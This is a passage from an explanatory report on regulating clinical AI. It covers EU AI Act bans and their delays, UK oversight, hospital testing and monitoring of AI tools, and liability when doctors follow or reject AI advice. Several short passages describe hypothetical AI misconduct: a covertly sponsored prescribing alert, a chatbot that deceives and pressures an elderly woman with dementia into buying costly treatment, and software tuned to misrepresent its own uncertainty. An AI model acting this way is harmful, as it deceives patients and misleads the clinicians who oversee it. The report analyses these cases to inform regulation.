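The ban would probably not have covered Practice Fusion's pain alert, because the alert appears to have followed a fixed rule, and recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

Suppose instead that a model trained on prescribing records decides which doctors see an alert for an opioid painkiller, and when, and that the drug's manufacturer has secretly paid for the alert. Doctors would take it for neutral medical advice, so there is a strong case that it is deceptive. The European Commission points out that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. A regulator would also need evidence that the alert was likely to change prescriptions. Opioid dependence is clearly a significant harm. It would fall on patients rather than on the doctors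 whose behaviour changed, but the ban covers harm to others.

The ban probably would not apply if the alert promoted a blood-pressure drug that works as well as its rivals but costs €10 a month more. The sponsor would still be secret, but an extra €120 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm. This is a serious gap, because the adverts in the experiment by Omar and colleagues mostly shifted choices between acceptable drugs. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on medicines, may cover some of it because it requires drug advertising to be objective and not misleading. The US anti-kickback law is better suited to such cases because it punishes the payment itself.

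The ban on exploiting vulnerable people could apply more easily to a chatbot. Suppose a private clinic's chatbot falsely tells a 79-year-old woman with early dementia that she will lose the use of her legs unless she books a €6,000 course of injections today. The pressure exploits her age and disability. The guidelines give a similar example, in which AI targets older people with expensive medical treatments and they lose their savings. If the chatbot put the same pressure on a healthy 40-year-old man, a regulator would have to rely on the general ban on deception and show that the false claim had impaired his ability to decide.

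Pressure alone does not make a chatbot illegal. Suppose a chatbot reminds a man with diabetes every day that skipping insulin could put him in hospital. The reminders may annoy him, but the reason they give is true and relevant, and their purpose is obvious, so they would count as persuasion under the guidelines.

The bans cover use as well as sale, so a clinic could face a fine along with the developer. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

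### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's rules for high-risk AI in July 2026, before most of them had started to apply. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
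| High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a fair argument for some delay. If makers and notified bodies do not know what counts as effective oversight, they may spend heavily on paperwork that later standards make useless, and hospitals may wait longer for good tools.

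In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly. Hospitals will buy many tools before August 2028 without the protection of Article 14, although the Medical Device Regulation will still require makers to reduce the risk of errors in using a device.

The delay also matters after 2028, because the rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. A company that sold its first copy in June 2028 could therefore sell the unchanged software to other hospitals in 2031 without meeting Article 14. The exemption may matter little for language models, which developers replace often, but a mammography product could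 stay the same for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline should cover at least some public hospitals.

The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies to hospitals. The original Act required hospitals to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers decided that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The data protection authorities had wanted to keep the original duty, arguing that encouragement from governments should add to it rather than replace it.

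The loss is probably small for automation bias, since general warnings about AI have done little to prevent it in experiments. Hospitals will also have to train the people who oversee high-risk systems once Article 26 applies.

The AI Act's overlap with medical device law caused the most trouble in the negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of regulated products delayed a deal expected in April 2026. Device makers had argued that two sets of rules would duplicate paperwork and slow access to new tools. They wanted medical devices moved to Section B of the list, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Lawmakers moved machinery there but left medical devices in Section A.

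Device makers did get a compromise. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain AI Act requirements because device law already protects people equally well. These limits can affect Article 14 but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Commission would find it hard to justify limiting the requirement on automation bias, because the device rules address errors in use but do not mention the bias or require makers to help people stay aware of it. Makers should still be able to use one study for both laws, and by 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidance on avoiding duplication.

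Medical devices may still move to Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a separate revision of the device regulations. If lawmakers agree, Article 14 would no longer apply directly to clinical AI, and its requirements would protect patients only if the EU wrote them into device law.

### The World Health Organization and the United Kingdom

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to approve or ban a tool, but its guidance describes automation bias more fully than the AI Act does. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images and other data as well as text, warns that clinicians and patients may overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed and may hand difficult choices to a model that should not make them. The WHO recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve such models for health care, and that independent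 auditors examine widely used models after release. Its broader 2021 guidance says humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Neither document sets a maximum rate of errors that clinicians may accept.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, oversees clinical AI mainly through the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which do not mention automation bias and allow makers to certify some low-risk software themselves. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. England also has two NHS safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a record of hazards and the steps taken to control them, so a hospital can list automation bias as a hazard and ask the maker for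 its evidence. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, whose recommendations are due in 2026.

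## Hospital approval, monitoring and legal liability

When a regulator reviews a tool before sale, it assesses the tool in general, so a hospital still has to decide whether the tool will help its own staff treat its own patients. The hospital may have to compensate those patients if it decides badly.

Guidance for hospitals is recent. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that includes continuous quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems. In September 2026 NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, advised hospitals on contracts, records and liability for AI. That month the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published recommendations that include a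 staged rollout of new tools and continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations.

### Approving a tool

A hospital that wants software to mark suspected bleeding on head CT scans should first write down exactly how it will use the software. For example, the definition might say that the software marks scans of adults from the emergency department, that the radiologist on duty sees the marks, and that a radiologist still reads every scan. The hospital can then tell when use has spread beyond this definition. If emergency doctors begin acting on the marks at night, before a radiologist has looked at the scan, they are using the software in a way that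 nobody has tested. The definition also helps the hospital establish which legal review the software needed before sale.

Next, the hospital asks the maker for evidence of how clinicians perform with the tool. It needs to know how accurate radiologists were without the software, when its output was correct, and when its output was wrong, and which version they used. If the maker does not have these figures, the hospital has to collect the data itself.

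A local test comes next, because AI products may "perform differently in different settings", according to the National Commission, quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The hospital can run the software on stored scans whose correct results it knows, so no patient is at risk. If the software finds about 80% of bleeds, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points takes 62 scans with a bleed. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the hospital needs about 1,240 scans in total. This tests only the software, so the hospital should then run a test with seeded errors to measure how many of the software's mistakes its radiologists catch.

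Before signing a contract, the hospital checks who funds the tool and whether a sponsor can influence its output. NHS Resolution also advises hospitals to make the manufacturer hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree with it on a clear way to recover money after a claim. Manufacturers may resist these terms. Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports a complaint from the Medical Protection Society (MPS), which defends doctors against claims, that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility by contract. The hospital should also insist on notice before each update, because a new version may make different mistakes from the version the hospital tested.

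The local results help the hospital choose a workflow. If the radiologists and the software miss different bleeds, the radiologists could read each scan first and then see the software's marks. If the software is much worse than the radiologists, the hospital may do better without it.

The hospital then pilots the software with a limited group, such as the night shifts in one of its two emergency departments. Switching the software on for a random half of those nights would give a fair comparison, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. In England, the state indemnity scheme for NHS hospitals covers pilots in which they diagnose or treat NHS patients, so hospitals there need not skip this step for fear of being uninsured.

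Finally, before the pilot begins, the hospital agrees on conditions for stopping. Existing monitoring systems offer little help with this. A research report from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare describes AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK regulator tests real products with their makers. It found that existing monitoring gives limited support for detecting automation bias or drift, a change in a model's performance over time, and that there was a need for "clearer thresholds for action". For the head-scan software, the conditions might look like this:

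| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The share of bleeds found in a quarter falls more than 15 points below the local test | Switches the software off until it knows why |
| Radiologists follow clearly more seeded errors than in the first test | Changes the workflow and tests again |
| The maker releases a new version | Repeats the local test before using it |
| A sponsor turns out to have influenced the output | Stops using the software |

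The 15-point margin allows for chance, because both figures may be based on only about 60 bleeds. Someone also needs the authority to switch the software off at night without calling a meeting.

These measures don't work if the hospital can no longer manage without the software. A department that has cut its night staff because the AI seemed reliable will find reasons to keep using it.

### Failures that one clinician cannot see

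The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right, but nobody using it in routine care detected how badly it performed. Sánchez reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which means the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Doctors would have noticed the false alarms, since there were about seven for every correct alert. But a hospital might accept that many from a model that caught nearly every case, so the false alarms alone did not show that the model was failing. The missed cases were harder to notice. When a patient develops sepsis without an alert, the doctor diagnoses it from the fever, blood pressure and blood tests, and has no particular reason to think about the software.

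Even a doctor who kept count would see too few cases to judge a model's accuracy. If a model catches 33% of sepsis cases, about 31% of doctors who treat six sepsis patients in a year would see it catch at least three of them. A hospital with 600 cases could expect about 400 misses, too many to attribute to chance.

A simple way for a hospital to check a sepsis alert system is to list every patient who had sepsis and count how many had an alert before a doctor started treatment. Later alerts may look like successes in the vendor's statistics, but they came too late to prompt treatment.

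### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a tool, because the software records each override. Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 (5%) are wrong, and clinicians override 20 (1%). Even if all 20 overridden recommendations were wrong, clinicians accepted the other 80 wrong ones.

The true number could be anywhere from 80 to 100, because the override rate does not show which recommendations clinicians rejected. A higher rate would not show this either.

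| Overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (1%), all of wrong recommendations | 80 | 0 |
| 20 (1%), all of good recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| 100 (5%), all of wrong recommendations | 0 | 0 |
| 100 (5%), only 10 of wrong recommendations | 90 | 90 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, which also equals the tool's error rate. A committee that saw only the override rate and the error rate might think its clinicians were catching every mistake, when they could be missing 90 of the 100.

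Changes in the override rate over time are also ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the tool may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking its output. The rate also leaves out omission errors, because clinicians cannot override a warning that never appeared.

To find out what clinicians accept, someone has to review a random sample of recommendations that includes accepted ones. The reviewer should assess the patient's record before seeing the tool's recommendation, since automation bias can affect reviewers too. At six minutes each, 100 reviews a month take ten hours.

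If a tool's error rate is 5%, a monthly sample of 100 recommendations will contain about five wrong ones. The hospital might decide to investigate if it finds ten or more. But if the error rate doubled to 10%, one month's sample would reach that threshold only 55% of the time. If the hospital combined three months' samples and set the threshold at 23 out of 300, it would notice the change about 93% of the time. Either threshold would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time if the error rate had not changed. Three months is too long to wait when a tool's errors can kill within hours, so such a tool needs a larger monthly sample.

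The reviewer can also record whether the clinician followed each wrong recommendation. This gives a false acceptance rate from real practice, though at five wrong recommendations a month the rate would rest on only 60 cases a year. The hospital also needs a separate sample of patients for whom the tool recommended nothing.

### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

In English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, provided that opinion stands up to logic. Lawyers call these the Bolam and Bolitho tests, after two court cases. NHS Resolution says they remain central to claims involving AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of a legal statement from July 2026, also says that Bolam still applies, and that NHS hospitals have a non-delegable duty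 of care, which means they remain responsible to the patient even if they delegate part of the work.

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI cannot simply blame the software. NHS Resolution says that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. In a claim, lawyers may ask whether the doctor relied on the AI appropriately, used it as trained and approved, and took its known limitations into account.

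The Medical Protection Society (MPS)'s *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives an invented example of a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her family doctor prescribes it, and a week later she is in intensive care with bleeding from the gut. MPS accepts that the doctor is responsible for the prescription but thinks the AI system's maker should also be liable.

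If the AI had correctly recommended a lower dose and the GP had ignored it because the woman seemed well, her lawyers could use the recommendation as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. MPS fears doctors will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system they do not control and may barely understand.

MPS defends doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them. Its claim that the doctors in its examples could be "wholly liable" overstates what many of them would personally have to pay, because NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care, even if an employee used AI outside the approved process. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence, and a doctor whose employer pays the damages can still face a complaint, an investigation and years of worry.

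### English claims that mention AI

As of September 2026, no English court had clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI, according to NHS Resolution. The cases MPS describes are hypothetical, and it warns that claims may take years to appear because patients often discover harm late and lawsuits are slow.

The first claims involving AI may also be hard to find. NHS Resolution received 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. A freedom of information request, NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*, asked how many claims since 2014 had technology, software or AI as a primary cause, but none of the categories in its title is specific to AI. If a radiologist missed a cancer that AI software had left unmarked, staff would probably record the claim as a missed diagnosis.

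The patient may not know that AI was involved. NHS Resolution therefore advises hospitals to record which AI tools and versions they were using at any given time. Without these records, neither side in a claim could establish years later what the doctor saw on the screen.

### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

The best evidence on how people assign blame comes from mock trials in the United States. Bettelheim (2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University in a November Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults each answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

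Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which some participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The others read about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The article gives most of the results for the brain bleed.

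| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer blamed the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

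AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 participants in the brain-bleed case, or about 130 for each version of the story. With groups of that size, the drop from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, but the rise to 72.9% is probably too large for that.

Bernstein thinks that people treat AI as magic that gets everything right, and the effect of the error rates supports this. A simpler explanation is that an AI warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so it is fair to expect more care from a radiologist who dismisses one than from a radiologist without AI. The experiment did not include a human colleague who spotted the bleed, so it cannot show whether jurors give an AI's warning more weight than a person's.

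The participants also decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Many claims settle before trial. In England, judges decide negligence claims, so the percentages are a poor guide to outcomes there.

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. About 53% faulted one who read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

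The patient suffered the same harm in both versions of the experiment. Reading twice made the radiologist look more careful, and may be more careful, but the experiment did not test whether it prevents errors. Deciding first made little difference in the mammography study by Pesapane's team, so a decide-first workflow could protect a hospital's doctors in court much more than it protects patients from harm.

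### Whether liability encourages checking

These results give doctors a reason to defer to an AI's warnings. Suppose software flags 60 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and the radiologist is right about 59 of them. Ordering another test for all 60 patients would find the one real abnormality. This may be worthwhile if the test is a second head scan to check for a brain bleed. It probably isn't if the test is a lung biopsy, which can itself cause harm. But legal risk gives the radiologist a reason to order more tests in both cases, and patients and insurers pay for them. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein also worries about such defensive medicine.

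Liability gives doctors little reason to look again when the AI finds nothing. Participants did not blame a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI any more than one who missed it while working without AI. A doctor who wants to avoid blame would therefore investigate every mark and check unmarked scans less carefully. Experienced radiologists in the NHS eye-tracking study missed many cancers on unmarked scans.

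The formal legal standard encourages checking more strongly, since a lawyer may ask whether the doctor used independent judgement. But a court mostly sees what the doctor wrote down. A note such as "AI output reviewed, I agree" takes two seconds to type and is weak evidence that the doctor checked the output. A note of the finding that led the doctor to accept or reject the advice is better evidence, and writing it takes at least some thought.

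Hospitals can reduce the pressure on doctors to defer to an AI tool by recording its local error rates. If a doctor reasonably rejects a warning and turns out to be wrong, the hospital can show how many of the tool's warnings are false. If the hospital knew about a problem and did nothing, the same records could help the patient's lawyers show that.

### Moving liability to makers or hospitals

Uncertainty about liability affects whether hospitals use AI at all. Members of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that it was a significant obstacle, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The main proposals differ in who would bear more of the cost.

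| Proposal | Who would bear more of the cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shield clinicians by law | Makers, hospitals or, if neither is liable, the patient | Clinicians have less reason to check |
| Strict liability for defective AI | Makers | Makers design tools to flag too much |
| Liability for the hospital that chose the tool | Hospitals, which may recover from makers | Small hospitals cannot afford to test tools |
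| Liability according to why the AI was unsure | Clinicians or makers, depending on the case | The maker's own software affects who pays |

According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure would help hospitals regardless of who is liable. A complete shield is harder to defend, because it would also protect a doctor who approved 40 recommendations without reading them.

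The Medical Protection Society (MPS) wants the UK to hold makers of AI tools strictly liable, so a patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. The UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and mainly covers physical goods, so it probably doesn't apply to standalone software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, closes this gap by expressly covering AI. Under the directive, makers cannot escape liability through contract terms, and a court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. MPS expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, but not in the rest of the UK.

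Strict liability would give makers a reason to fix errors that doctors cannot see. But it may cover fewer cases than MPS hopes. If a maker discloses that its software misses one cancer in ten, a court might not consider the software defective for missing one. Makers could also reduce their own risk by having their software flag more scans or recommend more tests, as chatbots already tend to do. Doctors would face more warnings that they feel unable to ignore.

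LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing liability according to why an AI system was uncertain. The clinician would be responsible for the choice of treatment if the medical evidence supports several, and the developer would be responsible if the system had too little data on similar patients and failed to detect this. In their survey of prescribers, respondents assigned more responsibility for harm to organisations than to individuals when an AI prescribed on its own. The prescribers accepted more responsibility when the system had passed the case to a clinician for review.

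This seems fair in principle, but much of the evidence about which kind of uncertainty was involved would come from the software itself. A developer could save money by tuning the software to present gaps in its knowledge as difficult medical choices. Courts would need outside experts to rerun the model on the case, which would require access to the exact version the clinician used.

Hospitals are the most practical first target for compensation claims, since they choose the tool, the workflow and the number of staff available to check it. Claims in England already work much like this, and NHS Resolution considers it far more likely that patients will sue the NHS organisation than the developer. A patient who sues the organisation can seek compensation without first working out whether the doctor or the software made the decisive mistake.

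Hospitals should not bear the whole cost, though, because they cannot see or correct a fault inside the model. A hospital should be able to recover the money from a maker that hid a known weakness. But the hospital should pay if the maker disclosed that the tool often missed small bleeds and the hospital used it at night without a radiologist. A law guaranteeing these terms would help small clinics most.
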